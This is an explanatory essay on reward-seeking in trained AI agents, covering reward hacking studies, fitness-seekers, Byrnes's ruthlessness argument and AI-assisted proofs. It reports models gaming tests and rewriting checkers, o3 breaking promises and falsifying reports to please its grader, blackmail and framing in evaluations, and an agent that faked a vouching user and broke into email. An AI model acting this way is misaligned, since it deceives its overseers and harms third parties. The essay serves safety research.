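4. *An agent with other goals has a reason to leave its reward alone.* A robot that wants tidy rooms can predict that pressing its own reward button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then tidy less.

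Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that maximises reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a real agent must leave some actions untried, and tampering with its reward may be one of them.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in proportion to reward. These include the usual outcome-based training of language models. But he had also said in the original essay that he hadn't analysed what happens when this training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before its first rewarded attempt, so the second premise is doubtful for language-model agents. Turner has since withdrawn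 the part of his argument that relied on that premise. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

### What the trained system computes

Branwen argues that a trained system need not share the limits of its training method. A training rule that doesn't represent an environment can still produce a network that pursues reward, as he thinks it does in his two-armed bandit example. He also points out that evolution produced people who plan, though it doesn't plan itself. He thinks language models do optimise reward and that this is why they cheat on tests.

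The bandit example is weaker support for this than it seems. The bandit's network received its past rewards as input, whereas a coding agent usually sees test results and has to guess its score. Getting the reward is also the whole task in the bandit, so the example can't show which an agent would pursue if it had to choose between the reward and the task.

Herd thinks Turner's claim doesn't apply to capable agents, because they choose actions by predicting consequences. He argues that people do optimise for reward, but badly. For example, they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life, partly because the thought of abandoning their families outweighs everything else they imagine. He expects a more rational planner to estimate its future reward more accurately and pursue it more strictly.

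This follows only if the planner ranks outcomes by the reward it expects to receive, and it could rank them by something else. For example, a coding agent might have three options. It can try to fix the bug, which works 60% of the time. It can write code that just returns the answers the tests expect, which gets past the checker 90% of the time. Or it can leave the bug alone and rewrite the checker to record a success.

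| Action | Chance the bug is fixed | Chance the present checker would approve the code | Expected recorded score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Return the expected answers | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite the checker | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three planners with the same accurate world model would choose three different actions if each maximised a different column of the table. The middle column corresponds to a design that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed formally. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they showed that an agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward process, and that this incentive disappears if the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. The table shows that such an agent could still cheat.

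So the disagreement is about what the trained network computes when it compares its options. We can't tell this from the fact that its training was model-free or that the agent plans.

### Cheating without wanting reward

Turner has since argued that the cheating seen in language models is not evidence against his essay. Researchers use "reward hacking" both for finding an unintended solution, such as special-casing the tests, and for trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly all observed cases are of the first kind. When researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that gradually led up to editing its own reward function, the model edited the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

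He adds that a model's written reasoning can't settle whether reward is its goal. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying what it has read about AIs. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Experiments in toy environments show that agents can score well without doing what the designers wanted, whatever the agents' motives. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models small grid puzzles with a visible score and a hidden score for safe behaviour. In a boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single rewarded tile instead of going round the track. In another puzzle, it took a forbidden shortcut and averaged 28.1 on the visible score but only 13.4 on the hidden one.

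The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of these failures could be misunderstandings. When the researchers told one Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score in the race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 of a Qwen reasoning model that hadn't been told. A misunderstanding can also produce a good score. The reasoning model did very well on a test of whether agents resist interruption, but only because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

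Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible score. The gap between the two scores widened because the models converged on strategies that already earned reward before they found the safe ones. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever the agent already does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test whether a model is pursuing its grader's approval, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

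The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them. If f is a style, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and leadership doesn't) − (rate of f when leadership wants f and the grader doesn't)

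A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over those of a second authority. The researchers put the beliefs in the weights because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They included the second authority because early trials with the grader alone had failed. In those trials, a model that learned what the grader liked would often infer that users liked it too.

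They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

In another version, honesty conflicted with finishing the task, because the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed.

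| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report. In one late-stage transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, promised not to use the tool, and then used it.

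In effect, this is a reward revaluation test. The documents changed which actions the model expected to be rewarded, and its behaviour changed without any new rewarded attempts. A fixed habit of using the editing tool would have persisted in both copies. The result is evidence against the idea that reward shapes a language model without the model ever taking reward into account. It doesn't establish that the model searched through consequences, since "do what the grader scores highly" could itself be a general habit.

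Evidence from the internals of other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat from those that aren't. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

None of this shows a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. A model that breaks a promise to finish its work hasn't given up the task for the reward. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, hidden data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. But the researchers picked that example by hand. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints chose their final action to suit the grader in about 40% of transcripts, which is frequent but not consistent. The method also can't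 distinguish pursuing approval for its own sake from pursuing it as a means to another end.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Released models also get safety training, which could reduce reward-seeking or teach a model to hide it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given a prompt in which the grader and the user conflicted, it recognised that it was being tested and sided with the user.

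### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained to cheat by editing test files. For one style of code, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that particular trick.

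Models that learn to cheat on tests can also learn misconduct that has nothing to do with tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained in coding environments with exploitable faults went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran, and the prompt hinted at how to do this. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

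The researchers then put these models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

A change to the training prompt, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this. When the prompt said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Models trained with and without this prompt both earned reward by cheating, so reward alone can't explain the difference in their other behaviour. The result fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what it strengthens, which here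 would be cheating against the developer's wishes without the prompt and following instructions with it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then endorsed the idea, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misconduct scale from 0 to 1, while the other models' runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. So a model's stated opinion of cheating doesn't reliably predict what it will learn from cheating.

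How far misconduct spreads also varies between models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack tests. The model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive about its use of tools during training, while a comparison model became less so. Inoculation prompting doesn't always help either. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

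### Other goals that training would favour

If reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, uses the term "fitness-seeker" for an AI that wants to be selected by its training and deployment, or wants something that leads almost directly to being selected. It describes three kinds:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants the highest reward for its current attempt.
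- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants the highest return for its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With a single reward at the end of an attempt, it behaves just like the first kind. But it has no stake in rewards that came earlier, and its separate actions may cooperate less well in a takeover.
- A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the system that developers put to work, even if it has to give up reward to achieve this.

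All three are simple goals that apply to every training task. A schemer, which seeks selection only as a means to some long-term aim, must also reason that performing well serves that aim. Redwood Research suggests that training might gradually remove this reasoning because good performance never requires it. The essay doesn't claim that fitness-seekers are certain to arise. It excludes agents that cheat by rote, which it describes as less dangerous because they are less ambitious.

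These differences affect which models a test can detect. Developers could run what the essay calls an honest test, truthfully offering a model full control of its training in a sealed environment. A model that wants reward now should, if it believes the offer, set its reward to the maximum, which would reveal its goal. A model that wants to be deployed would decline, because accepting could prevent its deployment.

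If developers used such a test only to reject models, they would end up with fewer misaligned ones. But if they trained a model until it passed, they might teach it to disbelieve the offer, or replace a goal they could detect with one they couldn't.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human preferences, warned in a November 2026 lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarises one of the lecture's concerns as AI systems learning to game their grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had set a challenge. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and tried to hide this from the project's maintainer. It then invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

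The example shows how far an agent may go to complete a task. It doesn't show that the agent wanted a high grade, because one that cared only about completing the challenge could have done the same. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a remark from another of his lectures that is more relevant to reward-seeking. He said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. The late o3 checkpoint did this when its beliefs about the grader changed.

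### Designing rewards and guarding them

If Turner is right, developers need to know which computations each reward strengthens, but they don't need a reward function that would be safe to maximise. Two attempts with the same score can strengthen different computations, so someone has to check how the successful ones succeeded. Turner also recommends keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He expects the agent to have other goals by then and a reason to leave the button alone, but this is reassuring only if those goals are good.

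If Branwen and Herd are right, a capable agent will look for any difference between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants. An agent that cheats out of habit has to find a loophole by chance during training, but one that predicts its reward could exploit a new loophole the first time it sees it. Developers would then have to secure the reward channel against the agent, for example by running the checks on a machine it can't alter and hiding the grading code from it. The o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples in some tests. These measures would stop the agent from rewriting the checker, but it could still write code that wrongly passes the checks.

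Developers can most easily have outcomes judged by the current reward function when the scaffold has a separate scorer. They can keep a fixed copy of the scorer outside the agent's reach and use it to rate each predicted outcome.

Better grading is worthwhile on either view, but it may not be enough. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

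If fitness-seekers are the concern, developers need some high-quality checks that never influence training, because if they train a model against every check, they have no independent evidence left. Redwood Research adds that this may not be enough, since other changes to training can make a model better at avoiding detection. If the checks keep finding misalignment, a company in a race must either deploy a model it knows to be misaligned, train against the warning signs, or fall behind.

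## Whether arguments about brain-like planning agents apply

It is still uncertain whether outcome-based training makes reward a language model's goal. Steven Byrnes worries most about a different kind of AI, which he calls brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). It would have no human text to imitate and would get all its goals from reward.

### A planner that never stops learning

Nobody has built brain-like AGI. Byrnes expects it to learn and act by the same main methods as the human brain. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, guessed that a superintelligent version was 5 to 25 years away, but allowed that it could come sooner or later. It would have these parts:

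- *A learned world model.* The system learns to predict what it will observe next.
- *A planner.* It considers possible plans and uses the world model to predict their results.
- *Learned values.* A value function scores each predicted result, and the system chooses the plan with the highest score.
- *A reward function.* Programmers write code that scores what actually happens. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem play this role in people, making pain bad and eating when hungry good.
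- *Continuous learning.* The system's weights keep changing for as long as it runs.

A brain-like planning agent would be model-based by both the training definition and the decision-time definition. Byrnes thinks that for safety purposes it has more in common with MuZero than with any language model.

The planner needs learned values because the real reward arrives only after the system has acted. If ẑₚ is the predicted result of plan p, and V is the value function, the system chooses

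p* = argmax over p of V(ẑₚ)

In a simplified version with no later rewards, the actual reward then corrects the value by the same rule that applied to the habitual visitor in the lobby. Suppose the system gives a value of 5 to copying itself onto an outside server, but the reward function would score this as −10. With α at one half, the value drops to −2.5 and the system wouldn't choose the plan again, but this correction comes only after it has made the copy.

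Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this constant correction makes goal misgeneralisation unimportant in most situations. The exceptions are irreversible actions and things the system deliberately avoids trying, as a person might refuse a drug for fear of becoming addicted. But continuous learning makes the system harder to supervise. If it has spent six months building a company, a supervisor who hasn't learned the same things can't easily judge its decisions.

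Byrnes illustrates the lack of imitation with a man who joins a queue and gets an ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they already want ice cream. Brain-like AGI would learn about kindness in the same way, as a fact about how people behave. It would want to be kind as an end in itself only if the reward function gave it that desire, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write such a function.

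### From impressive feats to ruthlessness

By a ruthless AI, Byrnes means one that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care whether people live or die. His argument in *Foom & Doom 2* and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* has roughly this structure:

1. An AI that runs an innovative company for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain its success.
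2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either it imitates skilled people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.
3. Such a search is ruthless by default.
4. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond the human data it learned from.
5. Developers will keep working until they have AI that can go far beyond that data, because it would be enormously valuable.
6. Therefore, superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone finds new methods to prevent it.

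The third premise is that search can satisfy an innocent-sounding objective in ways nobody intended. A system that searches for whatever makes a person most likely to be happy might decide to drug them. An objective of not lying can become one of not getting caught. Byrnes also appeals to the experience of researchers who built planners and reinforcement learning agents before language models became popular, when, for example, one program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

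According to this argument, if language models' abilities keep coming mainly from imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and developers will eventually switch to another design. If someone gives them the full power of search, the third premise applies to them too. Byrnes expects the first outcome. He also claims that outcome-based training already pushes language models towards ruthlessness, because it selects for success by any available means.

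### The premises applied to three systems

The argument about brain-like planning agents applies only weakly to a chat model trained on human preferences. The model's answers are too good to be random, but imitation explains most of its ability. Optimising too hard for the reward learned from people's preferences can make the model less capable, and it may just repeat a word such as "bean".

An agent trained heavily on outcomes is harder to classify because search can happen during training or when the agent acts. Reinforcement learning searches for successful behaviour during training, but the finished agent may only repeat what training found, as the CoinRun agent did. A similar coding agent might have the ruthless habit of deleting failing tests without being able to invent a new ruthless plan. The third premise is much more worrying if the agent also searches when it acts.

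Such agents show some of the behaviour Byrnes predicts. For example, o3 broke promises to suit its grader. But Claude Mythos 5 dropped its original plan after reading an explicit statement that its target was real, so something other than success affected its behaviour.

A scaffold that simulates outcomes does search, but how ruthless its plans are depends on which actions its language model proposes and how its scorer ranks them. A scorer that imitates a decent person's judgement might reject the plan to seize the ambulances, even though a scorer that measures only speed would choose it.

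| Claim | Chat model | Agent trained heavily on outcomes | Scaffold that simulates outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its success needs an explanation | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Imitation and search are the only explanations | Holds, and imitation explains most of it | Holds if search during training counts | Holds, as a mixture of the two |
| Search makes it ruthless by default | Mostly doesn't apply | Holds in part | Depends on the proposals and the scorer |
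| Imitation can't take it far beyond human data | Plausible | Plausible, but it has other sources of ability | Plausible, but search may take it further |
| Outcome-based training makes it more ruthless | Doesn't apply | Some evidence for it | Applies only if the model inside had this training |

The fifth premise is a prediction about developers, so it doesn't belong in the table. It could turn out to be false if governments or developers stopped the research.

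Several readers doubt that imitation and search cover every possibility. One suggests that a model could think for a long time, save its best work and train on it. Byrnes replies that its mistakes would accumulate. If one accepted idea in 100 is wrong, and a new idea depends on 50 earlier ones, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong. Another reader points out that people learn from surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor a pursuit of goals. This is a good objection to the second premise as a claim about learning. Byrnes's own brain-like AGI would build its world model by correcting its predictions, which doesn't require goals. It would still need something else to decide how to use that knowledge.

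### Whether a planner could keep imitated values

A planner that starts as a language model might keep the human values it imitated. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks this is more likely than not, at least for roughly human-level AI. Developers would first train the model to have a good character, and it could then pursue goals as a good scientist or entrepreneur does, avoiding some actions on principle.

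Byrnes replies that an AI that keeps inventing new fields must keep updating its weights. Those updates require a standard for deciding which ideas to keep, and he thinks that standard would amount to an objective. Over time, training on that objective would dilute the influence of human text.

Suppose a model starts with 100 units of training on human text, and each later round adds 100 units of training on an objective. After 99 rounds, human text makes up 1% of the total. The commenter proposes continuing the character training. If it makes up 20 of the 100 units in each round, human text and character training together never fall below 20% of the total. This limits the dilution, but the 20 units may not have much influence if the other 80 reward the model for pretending to have a good character.

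The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, expects developers of a MuZero-like system would probably use language models as components. He also thinks many safety techniques, including interpretability, would carry over to such a system. This makes a complete separation between imitators and planners less likely than Byrnes suggests. However, a component that represents human values well wouldn't necessarily control the planner, and the planner could search for outcomes that the component wrongly rates as good.

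Another commenter points out that this flaw would make the system worse at ordinary work, because a planner that exploits errors in its own model makes plans that fail. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix it. But this incentive covers only errors that hurt performance, and a plan that works but harms someone outside the company may never show up as a failure.

Byrnes himself doesn't think a superintelligence must care only about future results. It could also want to be a good friend, for example, and apply all its intelligence to being one. He considers three arguments that such preferences wouldn't last:

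- More ruthless AIs might outcompete it. He replies that an AI comparable to a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could probably prevent rivals from arising without being completely ruthless itself.
- Its concern for future results might win out over its other preferences as it reflects on them. He hasn't seen a convincing version of this argument.
- Training might favour ruthless pursuit of reward. He finds this a real danger with the reward functions researchers normally use.

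Byrnes calls all three "directionally valid". A commenter adds that an AI with a rule against committing murder won't necessarily build a successor with the same rule, whereas an AI that wants more people to live has a reason to pass that goal on.

### Narrow rewards and hidden checks

Byrnes takes the training argument most seriously, so whether the concern applies depends heavily on what the agent is rewarded for. The reward in Tetris has nothing to do with people, so a program that exploits it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it were rewarded for honesty and consideration as well as success. Earlier game-playing agents may have been ruthless partly because their rewards were narrow.

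Byrnes accepts that some rewards could produce kinder motives, but he thinks the usual ones can't. If a reward depends only on behaviour that a judge can observe, an agent that avoids getting caught can earn as much as one that avoids wrongdoing. A ruthless agent can also earn reward by acting as a kind agent would, and act differently only when it benefits from doing so.

How often cheating earns more reward than honesty depends on how well the agent can tell when anyone is checking. Suppose an agent cheats 50 times, gaining 1 unit of reward each time it goes unnoticed and losing 20 each time it is caught. If it is caught twice, it gains 48 and loses 40, ending up 8 ahead of an honest agent. If it is caught three times, it gains 47 and loses 60, ending up 13 behind. Frequent hidden checks could therefore make honesty the better policy, as one commenter argues.

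Byrnes expects a superintelligence to work out when people are watching. The commenter replies that the checkers will become more capable too, and that, unlike with human cheats, they can inspect an AI's internal workings and run it through many versions of the same situation. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, because training an AI against what the inspectors find could teach it to hide its thoughts. He expects that discarding the AI and repeating the same training instead would produce the same result.

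The o3 experiments suggest that this part of the argument applies quite well to outcome-trained language models. It applies less well to a scaffold whose language model has had little outcome-based training, because the scaffold does the search and developers can change the scorer without retraining the model.

### Why most people aren't ruthless

People are the clearest counterexample to the claim that powerful planners are ruthless. They make long-term plans, run companies and invent new sciences, but most of them care about at least some other people.

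To separate caring from incentives, Byrnes imagines an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter during a blizzard. Nobody will arrive in time or find out what she does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter. A commenter objects that people have often treated others terribly when it was convenient, and that parental love is a special case. Byrnes replies that people who are cruel to their enemies and kind to their friends aren't ruthless in his sense.

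He attributes this kindness to innate social drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he cites as evidence small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus, some of which control parenting and social behaviour. He also argues that planning doesn't produce good motives by itself, because a MuZero whose reward is always zero would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice.

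The commenter who favours hidden checks thinks the mechanism may not matter. In the commenter's view, evolution favoured people who seemed like good allies, and most of them came to care about others, so similar pressure might work on AI. Byrnes answers that evolution shaped the human reward function over many generations, whereas AI programmers usually write a reward function and leave it fixed during training. Developers do abandon training methods that produce unpleasant products, but this is a much weaker form of the same selection, and it may favour AIs that only seem kind as much as those that are.

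Humans show that an agent can both plan and be kind. Byrnes agrees, and thinks there is probably a technical way to make brain-like AGI kind. He isn't certain, because kindness might require a human body and years of growing up among people. The third premise therefore describes what happens if developers don't find a way to do this. Language models at least start from human patterns of kindness, which brain-like AGI would lack.

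### New theorems in 2026

The fourth premise, that imitation can't go far beyond human data, has had its hardest test in mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (December 2025) judged that AI had contributed only modestly to finding new theorems. It noted that the internet has plenty of material on solving competition problems, but research papers rarely describe how their authors thought, so an imitator had few examples of research thinking to copy.

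By August 2026, an unreleased Claude model had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found an improved bound on the zeros of Riemann's zeta function. Anthropic describes the bound as an unintended by-product of the request. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a related statement, which human experts had already worked through.

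On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

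These results refute a simple version of the fourth premise, that language models can only reproduce what people already know. Byrnes holds the narrower view that a model can combine known ideas in new ways but can't keep developing new concepts and building on them. An August 2026 essay, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, fits this distinction. It classifies most AI results up to that point as either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques.

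It is too early to say the same of the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He moved from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like a combination of known ideas, but Alpöge released the proof without a conventional paper, and its 17 million lines could also contain new concepts. A commenter in a discussion started by Putera stresses that inventing concepts and definitions is an important part of mathematics.

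### Imitation, search or reinforcement

All three probably contributed to the new mathematics. Claude learned existing number theory from human writing. Search seems to have mattered for some results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the August essay suggests the AI found by combining learned intuition with extensive computation. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a program can check a formal proof and reward the model for a correct one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research.

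We can't tell how much each source contributed to the Riemann proof without knowing how much reinforcement learning Claude received. We can't tell from the proof's length either. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a pretrained model writes each step correctly half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is about 10⁻³⁰¹. If Lean checks each step and the model retries after every failure, the model needs only about 2,000 attempts at single steps. Lean checks only whether a step is valid, though, so the model or a person still has to choose steps that lead somewhere useful.

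This calculation matters because Byrnes has named three results that might make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model only on outcomes, without pretraining, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a kind model's written reasoning had become unrecognisable in any language. He might be confused if outcome-based training produced results that the pretrained model had almost no chance of producing, even with the best sampling methods. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet this last condition, since sampling with a checker can find very improbable proofs. A direct test would give the pretrained network the same guidance, checker and computing budget as the finished model.

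Human guidance makes the proof harder to interpret. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both his skill at directing AI and his access to better models and more computing power. Claude (2026), the listed author of the paper on the August result, credits an Anthropic employee with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Other discoveries seem to have needed less direction. Goedecke (2026) writes in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* that someone apparently got a cryptographic breakthrough from Claude Mythos by asking for one and telling it every few hours to keep looking.

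If search and reinforcement took these models beyond human knowledge, the results support Byrnes's claim that imitation isn't enough. They also make it more likely that developers can extend language models instead of replacing them, which he considered the less likely possibility. By his argument, that shouldn't reassure us. But finding proofs is one of the safer uses of relentless search. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips, and deceiving people would do little to help a system that only looks for proofs, unless it can tamper with the checker.

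### A century in a sealed box

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) proposes a more demanding test. He imagines sealing a country's worth of geniuses in a data centre with a virtual world to live in. After the equivalent of 100 years, they would have created new sciences and schools of philosophy. He predicts that language models as we know them could not do the same.

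Byrnes's main reason is that a finished model's weights don't change. He compares the model to a network trained to imitate another AI as that AI learns an Atari game over a million steps. The imitator might learn to play well, but to imitate the other AI's learning, it would have to reproduce a million steps of weight changes using only its temporary activations. A language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, but he thinks it can't imitate the process of learning well enough to master a field that nobody has invented.

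Byrnes proposes a smaller test, which nobody has run. Developers would remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult new questions, because it must understand matrices and matrix multiplication before it can understand eigenvectors, and each pass through the network would have to work all of this out again from unfamiliar text.

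A commenter replies that the model could write explanations suited to how it processes text and use them as the starting point for later passes, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook, and that no textbook could make the whole subject clear in a single pass. Reasoning models can build on their own notes for some tasks, but developing a new field of science would require far more of this than solving one problem.

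Even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights, developers could keep updating them. His argument about imitation doesn't rule this out, although he separately believes it wouldn't work for language models. A reader of Astral Codex Ten questions that belief. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely. The 2026 results show that AI can do the first two in formal mathematics with some human guidance. A proof checker could run inside the box, and later proofs could safely rely on a growing library of checked ones, which would also address his worry about accumulating mistakes.

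A proof checker can't be used to judge which definitions are worth having or which questions matter. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. Sealed agents that produced only correct but pointless theorems would fail Byrnes's test. Researchers could combine his two tests by giving sealed agents a proof checker and only the mathematics known before linear algebra, then seeing whether they invent linear algebra and use it to solve other problems.

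Byrnes also uses the box test to support the claim about ruthlessness, because he thinks an AI needs an objective to select ideas for centuries without human help. In mathematics, that objective could be harmless, such as finding proofs that pass the checker. In a field such as business strategy, the AI would have to judge ideas by what they achieve, and an objective that left out people's interests could do much more damage.
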